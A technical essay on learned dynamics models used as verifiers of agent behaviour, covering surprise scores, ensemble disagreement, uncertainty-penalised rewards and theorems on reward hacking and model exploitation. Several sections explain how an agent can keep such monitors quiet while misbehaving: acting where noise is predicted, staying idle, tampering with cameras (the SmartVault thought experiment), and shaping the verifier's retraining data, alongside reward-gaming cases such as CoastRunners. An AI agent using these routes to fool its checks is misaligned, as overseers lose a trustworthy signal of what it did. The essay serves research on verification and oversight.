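# Learned dynamics models as verifiers of agent behaviour

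## Learned dynamics models and the scores they give to behaviour

A learned dynamics model, or world model, is trained on data to predict the next situation from the current one and, usually, an action. Engineers build these models mostly so that robots and other agents can plan or practise without acting in the real world. The predictions can also be used to check behaviour. If a model predicts well how blocks slide, and a block in a recording slides differently, a program can use the size of the difference to raise an alarm or cut an agent's reward. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, defines a verifier as any mapping from a context and a candidate behaviour to a score. By this definition, a dynamics model is a verifier when someone uses its error or uncertainty as the score.

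### A block on a table

In *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing* (2017), a robot arm pushes a square block across a table with a vertical rod. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the block's position and orientation. An *action* is one short push, defined by the rod's point of contact, angle and speed. A fifth of a second later, the block is in a new state and the arm pushes again. The sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. The *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that picks each push based on the current state. The *reward* is a number that the designer assigns to each step, such as how many millimetres closer the block moved to a target.

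Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, searches for a policy with a high expected return

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t),$$

where $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward that the policy earns at step $t$ by taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the notation of Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, the transition model $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The real $T$ belongs to the table and the block. A learned dynamics model is an estimate of it, $\hat T$, made from data.

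$T$ is a probability rather than a single outcome because the same push does not always end the same way. The 2017 experimenters repeated each push 100 times. Although the pushes were identical to within the resolution of the sensors and motors, the block ended up in different places, with a spread of 10 to 40 per cent of the expected movement. *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data* (2018) traces most of this variability to mechanical causes. Much of the apparent randomness therefore comes from details missing from the recorded state, and a model without those details can only treat their effects as chance.

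### Training on recorded transitions

Each training example is a transition, which consists of a state, the action taken in it, and the state that followed. The simplest training method adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the squared difference between predicted and recorded next states. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, instead train a network to output a bell curve over the next state, whose mean and variance depend on the state and action. Their training loss is the negative log of the probability density that this curve gives to the recorded next state.

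The pushing experiments show why it is useful for a model to predict variance. Accuracy levelled off after fewer than 1,000 recorded pushes, or about five minutes of robot time. The experiments also compared a statistical model that assumed the same noise for every push with one that let the noise vary with the push. Their squared errors were almost equal, at 0.38 and 0.37 of the natural spread in the data, compared with 0.72 for a standard analytical model of friction. But the varying-noise model was clearly better on negative log-probability, where lower is better, at −3.73 compared with −2.82. A model can therefore predict the average outcome well and still badly misjudge how much scatter is normal, and a surprise score depends on that estimate of scatter.

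A tracking system measured the position of that block. Many robots have only cameras, and a model for such a robot can predict the next image pixel by pixel or predict in a *latent space*, a compressed representation in which a short list of numbers stands for each image. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) compressed each frame of a racing game to 32 numbers, then trained a second network on 10,000 recorded runs of random play to predict a distribution over the next 32 numbers. The paper also trained a game-playing policy inside such a model. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) likewise uses a separate encoder and predictor, but for a real robot arm. Its video encoder stays fixed, and the predictor learns from recordings of people operating the arm how the encoder's output changes with each action.

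Latent prediction is much faster than generating pixels. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that *V-JEPA 2*'s model takes about 16 seconds to plan one action, while a comparable system that generates pixels takes about four minutes. However, nobody can see what the model predicted by looking at a latent vector.

These models are now large. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained latent predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Half of their loss measures one-step predictions made from real encoded frames. The other half measures predictions made when the model starts from a few real frames and then receives its own predictions as input, step after step. A trajectory produced this way is an *imagined rollout*. Its actions may be real or hypothetical, but every state after the starting frames comes from the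 model.

### Four scores for one push

*Surprise* is the distance between an outcome and what the model predicted, and there are several ways to measure it. The plainest is *prediction error*,

$$e = \lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}\rVert,$$

the distance between the observed next state and the predicted one. Errors on single steps are jumpy, so monitoring systems usually average them. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, let the model predict 16 steps ahead and take the mean absolute difference once those steps have happened.

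Suppose the rod moves at 20 mm per second for 0.2 seconds, covering 4 mm, and pushes the block squarely in the middle. The model predicts that the block will move 4.0 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.8 mm. That is a fifth of the predicted movement, which is within the range measured on real pushes. The block moves only 2.0 mm, so the prediction error is 2.0 mm.

Whether 2.0 mm is a lot depends on the push, since some pushes are steady and others erratic. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, who monitor a robotic crane through noisy cameras, therefore divide each error by the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ that the model predicted for that step. Here that gives 2.0/0.8 = 2.5. The *negative log-likelihood* does the same job in a more principled way. For a single quantity $x$ with predicted mean $\mu$ and standard deviation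 $\sigma$, it is

$$-\log p(x) = \tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For the block, the negative log-likelihood is 0.70 + 3.12 = 3.82, compared with 0.70 if the block had moved exactly as predicted. If the push had been erratic, with a standard deviation of 1.6 mm, the same 2.0 mm shortfall would have scored only 2.17. The absolute values depend on the unit of length and can be negative, so only comparisons are meaningful. If the variance is the same for every push, negative log-likelihood and squared error give the same ranking.

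*Latent discrepancy* is prediction error measured in a latent space. An encoder $E$ turns the observed image $x_{t+1}$ into a vector, and the score is its distance from the predicted vector:

$$d = \lVert E(x_{t+1})-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert.$$

The score reflects only what the encoder keeps. If the encoder discards a block's orientation, an impossible spin will not raise the score.

All three scores need the outcome. *Ensemble disagreement* does not, because it measures *model uncertainty*: how unreliable the prediction itself is. Chua and colleagues separate two reasons for being unsure about a push. One is real scatter, which remains however much data the experimenter collects. The other is a shortage of data, which more recordings would cure. The variance that a single network outputs is meant to capture the scatter, and Chua and colleagues warn that it can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike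 the training data. To catch the shortage of data they train several copies of the network, five in their experiments, each on a different random resample of the recordings. Where data are plentiful the copies end up close together, and where data are thin they drift apart. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, use the variance of the copies' mean predictions,

$$u(s,a)=\mathrm{Var}_b\big[\mu_b(s,a)\big],$$

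where $\mu_b$ is the mean predicted by copy $b$. Five copies that learned from the same recordings can of course share a mistake, and then the disagreement is small where the error is large.

Model uncertainty can be measured without an ensemble. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) average the standard deviations that a single latent model predicts. In a simulated task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block, this score rose when they reduced the block's friction, but also when they only changed its colour. They use a *conformal threshold* to turn the score into an alarm. They take the highest smoothed score from each held-out normal trajectory and set the alarm level so that only a chosen fraction of these scores would exceed it. That fraction holds as the false-alarm rate as long as later normal trajectories resemble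 the held-out ones.

### Subtracting the score from the reward

A score can also change what an agent learns. The usual form is a penalised reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

in which $u$ is the score and $\lambda$ sets how much reward one unit of it costs. Yu and colleagues introduced this form for policies that train on imagined rollouts from a fixed set of recordings. Suppose the arm can choose between an ordinary push and one much faster than any in the data, with the reward equal to the predicted movement in millimetres and $\lambda = 0.5$:

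| Push | Predictions of five copies (mm) | Mean $r$ | Variance $u$ | $r - 0.5u$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3.8, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1, 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.012 | 3.99 |
| Very fast | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

Without the penalty, the policy would learn the fast push, even though the model has almost no information about it. The penalty makes the ordinary push score higher, but only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.25.

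Methods differ in how they compute $u$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as typically ensemble disagreement, which is what Li and colleagues use. The original MOPO implementation took the largest standard deviation predicted by any copy, which also grows with ordinary scatter. Yu and colleagues proved that the penalised return cannot overstate the true one if $u$ never understates the model's error and $\lambda$ is set to match, but they state that their practical $u$ has no such guarantee.

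### What happened and what the model imagined

The meaning of a high surprise score depends on where the trajectory came from. A trajectory is real, in the sense used here, if the physical world or a physics simulator separate from the learned model produced it. The event in a real trajectory did happen, whatever its score, so a high score has three possible causes: the model's training data lacked such situations, the sensors were wrong, or the environment or simulator behaved oddly.

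Domberg and Schildbach encountered all of these. Their error score rose when they increased gravity by half in a simulated walking task, and when they hit a real drone with a broomstick. Prediction errors also revealed flipped coordinate frames and delayed sensor readings while they were moving the drone's controller from simulation to hardware. The model mispredicted the drone's vertical speed throughout a normal flight, probably because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one. They stress that the error indicates a deviation, but not its cause or how dangerous it is.

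An imagined rollout has no real outcome to compare with the prediction. If a block glides easily to its target, the push may be good or the model may be wrong about friction. Prediction error cannot separate the two, since the model produced both the prediction and the "outcome". That leaves model uncertainty, or a second model's assessment, as evidence. Errors also accumulate as predictions become inputs. When Li and colleagues cut their model off from real observations of a four-legged robot, its error grew with every step, and disagreement within the ensemble grew with it, as $u$ should. A physics simulator has errors too, but its assumptions can be written down, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalises from them, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*.

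### Gaming the reward and gaming the model

*Reward gaming*, or reward hacking, means scoring highly on the stated reward while failing at what the designer wanted. Suppose the designer rewards every millimetre of movement towards the target but forgets to penalise movement away from it. A policy can then push the block forward and drag it back repeatedly until the episode ends. Each step is ordinary physics, so a dynamics model would give it a low surprise score. If the policy instead learns to jam the block into the simulated table until a bug in the simulator flings it at the target, the surprise should be large. These scores will therefore probably catch some kinds of reward gaming and miss others.

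*Model exploitation* means finding behaviour that looks good under a learned dynamics model because the model is wrong about that behaviour. It can happen even when the reward has no flaw. Li and colleagues saw it when they set the uncertainty penalty too low. Policies earned high reward in the learned model, but on the real dynamics the robot collided with things or could not walk at all.

The older alternative is a *fixed reward check*, a criterion written in advance that does not depend on a learned prediction. It may be a goal test (the block's centre is within 5 mm of the target at the end), a physical limit (the rod never exceeds a given force) or a logical specification of what must happen and when. The goal test would reject the back-and-forth policy, but it would pass the policy that exploits the simulator bug if the block ended in the right place.

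Wan and colleagues distinguish two ways to use any of these verifiers. Its score can sort behaviour produced without access to it, as when someone filters a set of recordings, or a policy can search against it, as when the score is part of the policy's reward. Occasional errors tend to average out in sorting, but under search one rare region where the score is wrong can ruin it, because the search leads the policy to that region. A score that works well on recordings may therefore fail when used in training. Do surprise and model uncertainty detect implausible and reward-gaming behaviour? Can an agent that trains against them learn to keep them low and still misbehave? Do they work any better than a check somebody could have written beforehand?

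## What surprise measures in theory, and why it can be exploited

In information theory, the expected surprise of an outcome is the sum of two parts, one from randomness in the world and one from error in the model. From this sum, we can see some of the ways an agent can misbehave while keeping its surprise score low.

### Entropy plus error

Suppose an event has a finite number of possible outcomes. Outcome $x$ really has probability $p(x)$, and the model gives it probability $q(x)$. The surprise of $x$ is $-\log q(x)$, which information theorists call *surprisal*. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. To get the expected surprise, weight each outcome by its true probability, then write $\log q(x)$ as $\log p(x) - \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$:

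$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log q(x)] = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\, q)}.$$

The first term is the *entropy* of the true outcome and depends only on the world. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the truth to the model, which is zero if the model is exactly right and positive otherwise. For a dynamics model, $p$ is the real transition probability $T(\cdot\mid s,a)$ and $q$ is its learned estimate.

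So even a perfect model has a positive surprise score whenever the outcome is random. As *Novelty or Surprise?* puts it in general terms, the expected surprisal of draws from a random source is the entropy of that source. For a fair coin that is one bit per toss. Here is how the two terms add up for three combinations of coin and model:

| Coin | Model's probability of heads | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Expected surprise (bits) |
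| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fair | 90% | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| Heads 99% of the time | 90% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the model is wrong about its coin, yet its expected surprise is less than a fifth of a perfect model's on a fair coin. This is a problem for a verifier, which needs the KL term to tell whether the dynamics have departed from the model, because the score gives only the sum of the KL term and the entropy. An agent can lower that sum by choosing predictable situations, whatever it does in them.

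Exploration researchers have met the same problem in reverse, because they reward agents for surprise in the hope that the agents will seek out what the model has yet to learn. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes that when transitions are random, the expected reward equals their entropy even if the dynamics model is perfect, so the agent seeks out the noisiest transitions. In a maze with a television showing noise, agents learned drastically more slowly, although some still reached the goal consistently after long training. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describes an agent rewarded for each new screen in the game *Pokémon Red*. It left the starting room as hoped, but then stayed in the first town, where animated flowers, water and passers-by kept producing new screens. A penalty on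 surprise instead pushes agents towards predictable situations.

One remedy is to estimate the entropy part and subtract it. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, do this for exploration, with the reward

$$r(s,a)=e(s,a\mid\theta_t)-\mathbb{E}\big[e(s,a\mid\theta_\infty)\big],$$

where $e$ is the prediction error, $\theta_t$ is the current model and $\theta_\infty$ is the model after training has converged. The second term is a noise floor, the error that would remain however long training went on. Nobody can observe it directly, so a second network learns to predict it from the error left after each update. In a small grid world that mixed learnable and random transitions, this reward led to a more accurate model than raw prediction error did.

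A verifier could use the same subtraction, and a fair coin would then score about zero on average. However, Bhaskara and Wang note that their floor also includes errors that this particular model cannot reduce because its capacity is limited. This helps exploration, since it stops the agent wasting time on things the model will never learn. In a verifier, the subtraction would also cancel the surprise from any behaviour in a region that the model persistently gets wrong, so bad behaviour there could go undetected.

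### Acting where the model predicts noise

Dividing the squared error by the predicted variance is another way to allow for noise, but a policy can exploit it too. Suppose the block ends up 2 mm from where the model predicted. If the model predicted a standard deviation of 1 mm, the score is $2^2/1^2 = 4$. If it predicted 10 mm, the score is $2^2/10^2 = 0.04$, a hundred times lower for the same deviation. A policy can therefore keep its score low by deviating where the model predicts a lot of scatter.

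The full negative log-likelihood partly closes this opening, because its $\log\sigma$ term charges for predicted noise whether or not an error occurs:

| Predicted $\sigma$ (mm) | Error (mm) | Error²/$\sigma^2$ | $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)$ | Negative log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.92 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 | 3.22 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.92 | 50.92 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 3.22 | 3.72 |

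An error of 2 mm is now slightly more surprising in the noisy region. But the noisy region adds only a constant $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to the surprise, while the amount it subtracts grows with the square of the error. Above about 2.2 mm, a deviation is less surprising in the noisy region, and at 10 mm its surprise is lower by a factor of nearly 14. The full likelihood therefore discourages small deviations in noisy places but still penalises large ones much less there than elsewhere.

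The predicted $\sigma$ is also learned, so it can be wrong. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found that training on the negative log-likelihood can make a network treat difficult cases as noise. The gradient that corrects the predicted mean contains a factor of $1/\sigma^2$, so examples with higher predicted variance get less weight. Early in training, the network fits the easy examples and lowers their predicted variance. It fits the hard examples badly and raises their predicted variance, which makes them still less likely to improve. In one test, a network trained this way was still far from fitting a simple sine wave with almost no noise after ten million updates, while training with plain squared error took about a hundred thousand.

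On a dataset of sliding objects, the network effectively ignored a fraction of the examples by predicting high uncertainty for them. Seitzer and colleagues found that these were the most important examples, because they captured non-trivial physical interactions. This matters for verification, since collisions and other contacts are a natural place to look for simulator bugs. If the model predicts high uncertainty for contacts, an agent that exploits one may get a lower surprise score than it should. Seitzer and colleagues largely fix the training problem by multiplying each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance, which restores some weight to the hard examples.

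### Staying still

Doing nothing is often the safest way to avoid surprise. Suppose a push earns 4 points and moves the block with a standard deviation of 0.8 mm, while leaving the block alone earns nothing and produces only sensor noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm. If the model predicts both distributions correctly, the expected negative log-likelihood is $1.42+\ln\sigma$, which is 1.20 for the push and −1.58 for doing nothing, a difference of 2.77. With a surprise penalty of $\lambda$ per unit, the policy does better by never touching the block once $\lambda$ exceeds $4/2.77\approx1.44$. The penalty then outweighs the task reward even though the model is accurate. Experimenters have seen the same collapse in video generation, where it produces static clips.

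Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued for years over a version of this in the *free energy principle*, a theory on which living things act to minimise surprise. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes and disputes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's objection that a creature with this motive would find a dark room and stay there. Defenders reply that surprise is always relative to a model. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, most animals have prior expectations of being fed and active, so being shut in a dark room would be highly surprising to them.

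The reply works for a model of which situations the creature should be in. A dynamics model usually predicts only the next state, given the current state and action. If the robot is in a dark room and chooses to stand still, the model correctly predicts that it will still be in a dark room. A designer could add a second model that learns what competent behaviour normally looks like and penalises departures from it. That would catch the idle robot, but it would also penalise good behaviour that nobody had demonstrated.

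### Loopholes that obey physics

In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an agent trained on the game's score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there hitting them, caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race. Dharna and colleagues report that it scored 20 per cent more than human players on average. In a *StarCraft II* combat task, the designers rewarded damage to enemy shields, which some enemy units could regenerate. The agents learned to leave those enemies alive, wait for their shields to recover and damage them again.

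Every step follows the rules, as with the policy that pushes the block back and forth, so surprise stays low, and a more accurate model would lower it further. Surprise measures whether an event was plausible, and a plausible event may still be unwanted. The dynamics don't include the goal that the boat should finish the race.

Surprise looks more promising as a check when the agent exploits a fault in the environment. Dharna and colleagues treat these cases separately, though they describe the boundary as fuzzy. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it over the hiders' walls, because the simulator let them apply force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. Hiders learned to push ramps through the corner of the arena and out of the game. A model of ordinary physics should give both behaviours a high surprise score, but a model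 trained on the simulator's own records might not give surfing a high score if those records already contained it.

### The vault and the camera

All of these scores depend on what the sensors report, so an agent that can influence the sensors can influence the score. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this tampering with the inputs of the reward function. Dharna and colleagues recount a mild case from an early experiment in which people watched pairs of video clips of a robotic claw and picked the clip where it seemed closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to be holding it. The experimenters solved this by adding visual depth cues. A claw hovering in front of an object breaks no law of physics, so there would have been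 no reason for a dynamics model to flag it.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an extreme case of the problem in a thought experiment. A building called the SmartVault uses sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. A learned predictor takes recent camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure carries out the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest. Some candidate plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these may lead to the theft of the diamond while making the camera show it safely on its pedestal.

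The predicted video of that plan looks perfect, so the search may well choose it. Christiano and colleagues point out that an accurate predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its internal computation, because otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show once it stopped showing the room. But the people judging the plan see only the predicted video.

The same argument applies to a surprise score. The verifier compares the predicted camera image with the actual one, and in this case both show a diamond. A stronger predictor does not help, since it predicts the faked image more reliably. Neither does a crude one that always predicts that the diamond stays in place, because that is what the camera shows. The surprise score would be high only for a model good enough to predict the theft but not the tampering, since it would predict an empty pedestal. Tampering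 might also cause a visible glitch, but a plan selected for how its footage looks will tend to avoid one.

More cameras would make the trick harder. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't think that is enough, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all. They also consider it dangerous to rely on ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. They would rather train a "reporter" that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is really there. But two different reporters fit the same training data: one that translates the predictor's internal computation into answers, and one that predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers match in every case simple enough for people to label correctly, but differ when the tampering is good enough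 to fool people.

The Alignment Research Center later proposed a different test in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which checks whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. On trusted footage, the model predicts a steady image because a stable object keeps reflecting light into the lens. If a robber swaps in a replica between two frames, the image is just as steady, but a different part of the model's computation accounts for it. The test therefore looks for anomalies in how the model arrives at its prediction rather than in the outcome, which is what surprise measures. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation" on which to build the test.

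### Supplying the data for the next model

Engineers often retrain a dynamics model on new recordings, which may come from the policy under test. Suppose a simulator bug flings the block across the table in one in a thousand recorded pushes from a certain position. A well-fitted model gives that outcome a probability of 0.001, which is a surprise of about 10 bits. Suppose the policy then learns to trigger the bug repeatedly, and a quarter of the pushes from that position in the next training set end this way. The retrained model gives the outcome a probability of about 0.25, so its surprise drops to about 2 bits and the verifier now scores the bug as normal behaviour.

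Everitt and colleagues count influencing a reward function's training as a form of tampering with the function. In their framework, an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise the reward it observes. An agent whose reward includes a surprise penalty meets both conditions if it can shape the verifier's training data.

Whether training produces such behaviour depends on the set-up. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studies learners that change the data they will later meet, such as a recommendation system that changes who its users are. It calls an incentive to do so "hidden" if the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist. Changing the training procedure can make learners act on the incentive, as they often did in experiments with population-based training, which trains many learners side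 by side and copies the more successful ones. But even without such an incentive, the bug in the example above would become less surprising because the policy keeps triggering it. Freezing the verifier, or retraining it only on recordings from a trusted source, prevents this but causes more false alarms as the robot wears and its surroundings change.

### Hackable rewards

These examples leave open whether a sufficiently careful designer could write a reward that no policy can game. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that this is nearly impossible, under a strict definition of gaming. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the reward that the designer really cares about, and $J_2(\pi)$ its return under the stated reward, or *proxy*. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains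 policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, some change of policy looks like an improvement but is a loss. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy assigns 1 to the attic and 0 to the other rooms, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner would prefer the latter. If the proxy assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen, it is still incomplete, but no choice of rooms produces such a reversal.

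The second proxy is safe only because the robot chooses among eight fixed combinations of rooms. Real policies usually assign probabilities to actions, and training adjusts these a little at a time. The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers any set of policies that contains an *open* subset, which is roughly a region where every action probability can move slightly up or down. On such a set, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

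The proof rests on a simple formula for the return:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The return is linear in these visit counts. Each reward function therefore ranks policies by how far they lie in one fixed direction in the space of visit counts. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small step goes forward along one and backward along the other, and an open set always has room for that step. It does not help to consider only policies close to the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets still contain open subsets.

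Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies with at least two different visit counts, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later found that this result also requires that the visit counts do not all lie on a single line.

A surprise penalty does not escape the first theorem. This is an inference from the theorem, but a short one. Take a frozen model $q$ and the penalised reward

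$$\tilde r(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\lambda\log q(s'\mid s,a).$$

Skalse and colleagues allow a reward to depend on the next state and then average over it. Doing that here, with the decomposition from the start of this discussion, gives

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\Big[H\big(T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\Vert\,q(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

This is a function of state and action, so the theorem applies to it. Unless the penalised reward ranks every policy as the designer would, some policy will score higher on it than another policy the designer would prefer. The entropy term makes a perfect match unlikely, since designers rarely care about predictability for its own sake. A penalty on ensemble disagreement is already a function of state and action, so it needs no averaging.

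The inference holds only if the model gives some probability to everything that can happen, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. It applies to a score averaged over several steps only if the state includes those steps. It does not apply to a verifier that engineers keep retraining, because the reward for the same transition then changes over time.

The theorem guarantees only that at least one pair of policies is ranked in the wrong order. It doesn't establish how much the designer would lose or how likely training is to find such a pair. The original reward was almost certainly hackable without the penalty too, so the theorem is no argument against adding one. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict". It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable because some policy would solve climate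 change and leave the dishes dirty, even though training is very unlikely to find that policy.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), offer a less strict definition of reward hacking. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy. By this standard, a surprise penalty could rank many pairs of policies in the wrong order and still be good enough, as long as training produces a better policy than the base policy.

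### Exploitable models

Skalse's theorem assumes that the dynamics are right and the reward is wrong. A policy that trains on imagined rollouts faces the opposite problem, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives it a matching definition. Keep the reward fixed, and let $J_T(\pi)$ be the return of $\pi$ in the real environment and $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ its return in the learned model. The two are *exploitable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

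$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi')>J_{\hat T}(\pi).$$

If a model predicts that very fast pushes move the block furthest, but on the real table they knock it over, the pair is exploitable. The definition concerns only how the two policies are ranked, whereas MOPO's guarantee concerns the size of the return.

The earlier proof does not carry over, because the return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. Changing where one action leads also changes the states visited in the rest of the trajectory. The 2026 paper instead uses the fact that, with finite states and actions and fixed dynamics, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. Such functions are smooth, and a relationship that holds between two of them on a small region also holds on the whole space.

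This allows an argument that compares the gradients of the two returns, one in the real environment and one in the model. Each gradient points in the direction that improves its return fastest. If the two gradients at a policy $\pi$ do not point in exactly the same direction, some small change $v$ to the policy improves the return in the model and lowers it in reality. For small $\varepsilon > 0$, the model then ranks $\pi+\varepsilon v$ above $\pi-\varepsilon v$, although $\pi-\varepsilon v$ is better in reality. The paper also proves that if the two gradients point the same way throughout an open region, the model and the environment rank all policies identically. Its Theorem 1 combines these cases to show that, on any set of policies with an open subset, two returns that are neither constant nor equivalent must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The result for learned models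 and Skalse's theorem both follow directly.

Comparing the gradients also suggests why exploitation is less common in practice than the theorem might imply. A disagreement exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions, but a small training step along the model's gradient lowers the real return only if the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. A fairly good model can therefore be exploitable in the formal sense while training on it still improves the real return for a long time.

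For finite sets of policies, Skalse's theory gives a general guarantee that a safe but imperfect proxy exists for rewards, but this guarantee does not carry over to transition models. The counterexample has two states and two actions, with a reward of 1 for action 0 in state 0 and for action 1 in state 1. One of the three allowed policies collects the reward at every step, another never does, and the third collects it only in state 0. Whatever the transitions, the first policy ranks highest, the second lowest and the third in between. Every transition model therefore gives the same ranking, so there is no unexploitable pair of models that rank the policies differently. This does not harm the designer in this example, because every model gives the correct order. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite policy sets would restore the guarantee.

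### How far ahead planning stays safe

Tiny reversals hardly matter in practice, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines *$\varepsilon$-exploitability*, in which the model and the environment must each prefer their own policy by more than $\varepsilon$. This version can be ruled out for short horizons. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let $\delta$ be the *total variation distance* between the model and the environment, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event after any state and action. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that count before discounting makes the rest negligible. No policy set is $\varepsilon$-exploitable as long as this horizon is at most

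$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

Set $\varepsilon=1$, so that the designer tolerates errors worth one step's maximum reward. If the model is never off by more than one percentage point, $\delta=0.01$ and

$$H=\frac{2+\sqrt{0+400}}{2}=11\text{ steps}.$$

If the model is a hundred times more accurate, $\delta=0.0001$ and $H=(2+200)/2=101$ steps, so the horizon is only about nine times as long.

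The proof bounds how far the two returns of a single policy can differ. With $h=1/(1-\gamma)$, that difference is at most

$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

The order of two policies can flip by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides only if the two differences add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, which requires $B$ to exceed $\varepsilon$. At $h=11$ and $\delta=0.01$, $B$ is $11-11/1.1=1$, which equals the tolerance.

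A simple case reaches this limit. An agent earns a reward of 1 per step until it falls into a trap, after which it earns nothing. One action is safe and the other carries a 1 per cent risk of the trap at every step, but the model swaps the two. Over an effective horizon of 11 steps, always taking the safe action is worth 11 and always taking the risky one is worth 10. An agent that plans with the model therefore chooses the risky action and loses 1. With a longer horizon, the same error causes a larger loss.

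Most models do better than this worst case. For two exploitable pairs of models in the paper's three-state examples with $\gamma=0.9$, the bound guaranteed safety only for tolerances above 8.79 and 8.52, but the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, respectively. The guarantee no longer holds beyond the safe horizon, but exploitation may still be small or absent.

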